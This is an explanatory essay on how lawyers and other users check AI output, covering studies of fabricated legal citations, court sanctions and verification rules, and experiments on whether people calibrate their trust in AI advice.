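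*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI agents on a harder task. The agents had to find the errors in excerpts from legal briefs and look up the cases themselves. An agent running on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. A lawyer could use the GPT-5 agent to find more of the errors or Claude Code to spend less time on false alarms, but neither could replace reading the sources.

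Some of the agents' mistakes came from lack of access. GPT-5 found only 53% of wrong page references, because the page numbers of many decisions are available only on the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions, is incomplete, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two-thirds of 132 genuine citations missing from it. People who represent themselves in court face the same obstacle, since few can pay for the commercial databases. Canadians, by contrast, can look up most decisions since 2001 in a free national database.

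### Invented cases in court

The best-known failure to check AI output came before most of these products existed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. In June 2023, a New York federal judge fined them $5,000 and attached the fake *Varghese* decision to the ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis then imported the fake decision's text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image.

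The lawyers could have looked up those cases in minutes. Despite the publicity, the problem has grown quickly. Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill. About 60% of the American cases in June involved people without a lawyer, and the rest involved lawyers.

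The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. It mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it omits errors that nobody noticed. Invented cases are also the easiest failure to notice, so filings that misdescribe real cases are probably much more common than the database suggests.

Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer whose filing contained invented quotations from real cases. When he corrected it, he removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate description of what the cases said. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself.

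Courts have responded with penalties and new rules. Many penalties are warnings or fines of a few thousand dollars, but some are much heavier. A New York judge ended one case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible for the false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A New York policy in force since June 1 offers judges a model rule they may adopt. The model rule requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI to understand the tool's limits, review the document carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material, and their signature certifies that they did so. Both states' rules also apply to people without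 lawyers. The rules are clearest about invented citations, which take the least time to check, and give much less guidance on how to look for missing authorities.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers gain much less from generative AI than its promoters suppose. Their duties to courts and clients require them to verify what it writes, so any gain in efficiency brings a matching increase in the need to check by hand, and the net value will often be negligible. Magesh and colleagues had described a similar dilemma, in which lawyers either check every statement and lose much of the time they saved, or skip the checks and neglect their duties.

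The times from the Vals AI test help illustrate how checking affects the time a tool saves. Suppose a question takes a lawyer 25 minutes without AI, and a tool answers it in five. If the lawyer spends ten minutes reading the cited sources, the tool saves ten minutes. If the lawyer then spends another 15 minutes searching for missing authorities, the work takes five minutes longer than it would have without the tool.

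Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that the argument rests on no new evidence. This is fair, and Yuvaraj presents the claim as a hypothesis, so readers need not accept that the work of checking always rises to match the savings. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which need light checking, from core legal work, which needs much more. For example, a lawyer who wants a first list of cases to read loses little if one is irrelevant.

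The argument also seems to set a higher standard for the tool than for the lawyer. Lawyers who do their own research can also miss a controlling case, and they rarely repeat the whole search to check. If a tool misses such cases no more often than a careful lawyer does, there is no more need to repeat its search than the lawyer's. The Vals AI results suggest that some tools may be that good on some questions, but a lawyer can't tell from an average score whether a tool is that good on a particular question.

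When a lawyer files a brief without checking it, the opposing lawyers, court clerks and judge have to check it instead. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, and more obscure cases, which take longer to verify. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check because the penalties for not checking outweigh the time saved. The growth of Charlotin's database suggests that some still don't, perhaps because they think they are unlikely to be caught.

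Some organisations may prefer a tool that stops after the first step and returns only the documents. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a public defender's office that explored generative AI and found that it failed to handle legal nuance, among other faults. The paper adds that generative models provide little information about their sources, which makes their answers hard to verify. Lawyers who use a search tool have to write the answer themselves, but they read the cases while doing so.

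### What vendors would have to publish

Lawyers could spend less time checking a tool's answers if they knew where it tends to fail. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI lets a lawyer verify less when earlier testing of a tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that the evidence for such a judgement hardly exists. Williams, who works for New York's court system, found that the rules and guidance there call for lawyers to understand each tool's limits, but rely on training, checklists and human review where evidence about those limits is lacking. Even the courts' own approval of an AI tool means only that the technology is safe to use, not that it suits any particular legal task.

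Williams sets out what a proper system of evaluation would report, and addresses the proposal mainly to computing researchers. A vendor that wanted to meet the same standard would have to publish:

- how often the tool makes each kind of error on each kind of task, such as inventing a citation, misquoting a source or misstating a ruling
- how serious those errors are, and how often a reviewer catches them
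- how the tool compares with current practice on the same task
- the conditions of the test, including the jurisdiction, the type and length of the documents, and the version of the tool
- new results whenever the tool or the law changes.

A hospital would recognise much of this list from the model cards that the US government has decided to stop requiring. The most unusual item is how often reviewers catch errors. Invented cases and missing cases may be equally common, but a lawyer is much more likely to notice an invented one. A vendor could measure how often lawyers catch errors by planting known errors in answers and counting how many of those errors the lawyers find.

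Williams points to one area of law where good evidence does exist, the search for documents in large lawsuits. Each side may have to search millions of documents for those it must hand over, and lawyers have long used software to help. They can check the results by reading a random sample and estimating what share of the relevant documents the software found. American courts have accepted this for more than a decade. Evaluating a research tool is harder because each answer is a new piece of writing and lawyers may disagree about the right answer.

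Testers can measure how often a tool misses relevant authorities across many questions, even though a lawyer would need a lot of work to rule out a missing authority in a single answer. The law firms in Vals AI's evaluation listed the sources they expected before anyone ran the tools. A vendor could pay experts to research a few hundred questions this way and publish how often its tool missed a controlling case in each area of law. A lawyer could then repeat the search in areas where the tool often misses such cases, and skip it where misses are rare and the stakes are low.

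## Experiments on whether users trust AI as much as its accuracy warrants

Knowing where a legal research tool tends to fail saves a lawyer time only if the lawyer adjusts their trust to match. Lee and See call this match between trust and reliability calibration. Researchers have tested how well people calibrate their trust in experiments with quizzes, mazes, meals and skin lesions. The researchers know the right answers and often choose which questions the AI will get wrong, so they can count how many errors each user accepts.

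### Does a model know when it is right?

Many AI systems attach a confidence level to each answer. Model calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence, such as 50% to 60% and 60% to 70%, and calculate:

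ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the group's average confidence, and accₘ is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. The first group has 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and the formula adds the two errors.

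A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it is right on 80 of 100 questions and gives 80% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Testers can use the AUC, which Epic reported for its sepsis alarm, to measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In this example, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

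A model's confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated yet perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model assigns 99% confidence to its 80 right answers and 98% to its 20 wrong ones, its ECE is about 19 points when testers put all the answers in one group. But its AUC is a perfect 1, and a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

### Does a user catch the errors?

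Testers need two rates to describe a user: how often the user accepts correct output, and how often the user catches wrong output. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user handles them like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| User rejects | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The user agrees with the AI on 92 of 100 answers, accepting 76 of the 80 correct ones (95%) and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The user therefore makes the right decision 80 times (76 correct answers accepted and 4 wrong ones rejected), as often as somebody who accepts everything without reading it. Checking the answers was worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

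Asking users how much they trust a system doesn't show how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an AI system's answer about research papers with the evidence for it. The 26 participants reported less trust in the AI when they used this interface, but the researchers found no significant change in how much people relied on the answers. A study this small could have missed a modest change, but the result is a reason to measure what people do as well as what they report.

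### What readers think a model knows

People who read a chatbot's answer normally see its words but not the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches the reader. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence.

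In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, but readers did little better than guessing. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The researchers had chosen many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most readers lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves. Experts would probably do better, and newer models may express doubt more clearly.

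In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". They were more confident in the answers when the explanations expressed more certainty, and also when they were longer. The extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

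Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings for which it did. Readers' estimates became better calibrated, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not answer more of the exam questions correctly themselves, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them the right one. A lawyer or doctor who can look up the answer would benefit more from such a warning.

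Confidence displays can also do harm if the model is overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was removed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not significantly change those ratings.

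### Explanations and forced pauses

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice an AI system's mistakes, and early experiments seemed to support this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) criticized those experiments because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one nutrition study, people scored 46% alone, the AI scored 75%, and people with the AI scored 74%. In such a study, an explanation can raise people's scores simply by persuading them to follow the AI more often.

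Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, did not raise accuracy further (88%). On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

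The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious enough to make them more careful.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

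On the questions the AI got wrong, the results for identifying the ingredient were:

| Design | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forced pause or extra step | 27% | 48% |

The forced pauses reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. Across all questions, people with the AI identified the ingredient 56% or 57% of the time, whether or not they had to pause, compared with 42% for people working alone. A pause is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a correct one.

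The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking its customers which they preferred could therefore end up with the one that led them to miss the most errors. The pauses seemed to help people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't.

### Why the results conflict

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze.

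The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 squares by 50), where finding the way without help takes much longer, but not in small or medium ones. People accepted more wrong answers when they received written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more effort to follow than a highlighted route. In a study with 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

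In these mazes, an explanation of a wrong answer always contained a visible mistake, because the route went through a wall. When the researchers turned the route blue from the wall onward, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Mistakes were seldom so easy to spot from the explanations in the earlier experiments. Reading an argument about a law school question takes almost as much effort as answering the question, and highlighted praise at the start of a beer review can distract the reader from a complaint at the end.

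Differences in the tasks and explanations tested account for much of the disagreement between studies. An explanation helps if the task is hard and the explanation is quick to check, especially if it exposes the AI's error. A chatbot can give an argument for a wrong answer that looks as good as its argument for a right one. A link to the exact passage in a court decision is more like a route drawn through a maze, because a lawyer can see whether the passage supports the claim.

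The bonus result might suggest that people will check carefully whenever enough is at stake. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found only a partial effect of this kind. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants answer "I don't know". They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question:

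| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Answered "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

AI users with money at stake consulted the AI less often and gave more correct answers than other AI users, but still did worse than people without access to it. In another experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

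Ten cents is a small incentive compared with what a doctor or lawyer has to lose. The participants also could not easily have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. If AI had usually been right in their experience, following its advice was not foolish. The experiments show how badly people can do when a tool fails without warning, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

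### Do warnings and disclosed limits help?

Developers might prevent such surprises by telling users what their system does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's result. The other four groups saw examples where the AI was confident, examples where it was not, both or none.

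Briefing people on this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect on their ratings of individual cases, and no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system. Their trust also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual results was calibrated, while the briefing explained about 3%.

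That comparison exaggerates the importance of the cases. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that person's set of cases, so two people who gave identical ratings could get different calibration scores. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the briefing explained about 5%. Participants did not learn the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong. The study is therefore weak evidence about learning from experience, though it gives good reason to doubt that a short notice about limits is enough.

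Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that tries to detect misplaced trust while people use it. The chatbot estimates a user's trust from their ratings and from whether they accept its answers. It estimates its own trustworthiness from the notes of a hidden observer, who also introduced some of its flaws. If the user's trust is too high relative to the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness, the chatbot warns them to verify the output carefully.

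Ding and colleagues had 15 people try software that estimates users' trust and gives warnings, and recorded 144 steps across tasks in hiring, finance and law. Estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 drops in quality. The warning had little visible effect by itself, as estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where it was too high. The researchers present the study as a trial of the software, and with so few people and no comparison group, it can't establish how well such warnings work.

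The trial also showed a risk in automating this kind of advice. The software took its initial trustworthiness score for the model, 0.925, from the model's result on a general knowledge benchmark. Every session therefore began with the software classifying the user's trust as too low, which triggers a message that the user can rely on the model. This message could itself cause over-reliance, because a high score on general knowledge is poor evidence that a chatbot can analyse a legal dispute.

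### Rare errors in a reliable system

People are less likely to catch an AI system's errors as the system improves. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, watching for the unexpected, while weakening the skills they need for it. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), later research supports this, finding that people monitor a system less as its failures become rarer. They also get worse at detecting a signal the rarer it is and the longer they watch.

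It is partly reasonable for users to check an AI less when it makes fewer errors. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches every error. Finding an error then takes ten minutes of checking on average if one answer in five is wrong, but almost 17 hours if one in 500 is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI told interviewers that they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry. One who had examined the AI's work at first said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

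A more accurate system can let fewer errors through even if its users pay less attention. In 1,000 answers, a system that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors, and a user who catches half of them misses 50. A system that is 99% accurate makes 10 errors, and a user who catches one of them misses nine. The improvement is worth having unless the nine missed errors are much more harmful than the 50, which could happen if the system handles easy cases perfectly and fails only on unusual and dangerous ones.

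Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" to mean the growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that repeated success increases reliance faster than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures are too rare to correct this. The paper is a perspective and doesn't estimate how common the problem is, but part of its argument follows from the fact that a short run without failures proves little. For example, a user who checks 100 answers from a system that makes one error in 200 has a 61% chance of finding no errors.

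An organisation can estimate the error rate much better by pooling all its users' checks. It could also plant known errors to test whether its staff still notice them, and a vendor of legal tools could do the same.

### Measuring reliance without asking about trust

Counting accepted errors can be unfair to users, because even someone who makes the best use of the available information will accept some wrong answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that allows for this and doesn't involve trust at all. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the AI and the person's own initial judgment differ:

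reliance level = P(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's initial answer)

These experiments compare how often a person follows the AI with how often an ideal decision-maker would follow it given the same information. A person who follows the AI more often than that over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies on it.

For example, suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 cases the test readings are clear, and the AI is right in 54 of them. In the other 40 the readings are unclear, and the AI is right in only 16. Three ways of using the AI give these results:

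| What the doctor does | Reliance level | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI only when the readings are clear | 60% | 54 + 24 = 78 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 54 + 16 = 70 |
| Follows the AI in 60 cases chosen at random | 60% | 42 + 12 = 54, on average |

A doctor who always follows the AI loses eight correct decisions by relying on it too much. A doctor who chooses at random relies on the AI exactly as often as they should, but loses 24 because they follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first kind of loss reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. The two need different remedies. Telling the second doctor to trust the AI less would not help, but showing them which readings are clear would.

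Even the best of the three policies accepts six wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. In a simple tally, the six would count as over-reliance and the 16 as under-reliance, although nobody with the same information could have done better.

To use this measure, a hospital would have to record each doctor's judgment before showing the AI's answer. This step is also one of the forced pauses that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so the measurement itself could make doctors more careful than usual.

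Benk and Sokol argue that even with better measurement, trust calibration is not a sound general goal. Following an AI system's advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. A person could instead adopt a fixed rule, proceed in small steps or wait for more information. A study that records only whether people accept the advice can't show whether one of these alternatives would have been wiser. AI systems can also change what their users want, which changes the standard for judging the advice. In reply to Guo and colleagues, Benk and Sokol argue that the group's method works only when the possible outcomes and the person's goals are already settled.

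Guo and colleagues' measure is still more useful than a questionnaire about trust when there is a right answer to check against, as with a sepsis diagnosis or a legal citation. For decisions with no right answer, such as whether to change careers, Benk and Sokol would ask whether the person considered suitable goals and options. They concede that this is difficult because people tend to judge a decision by its outcome.
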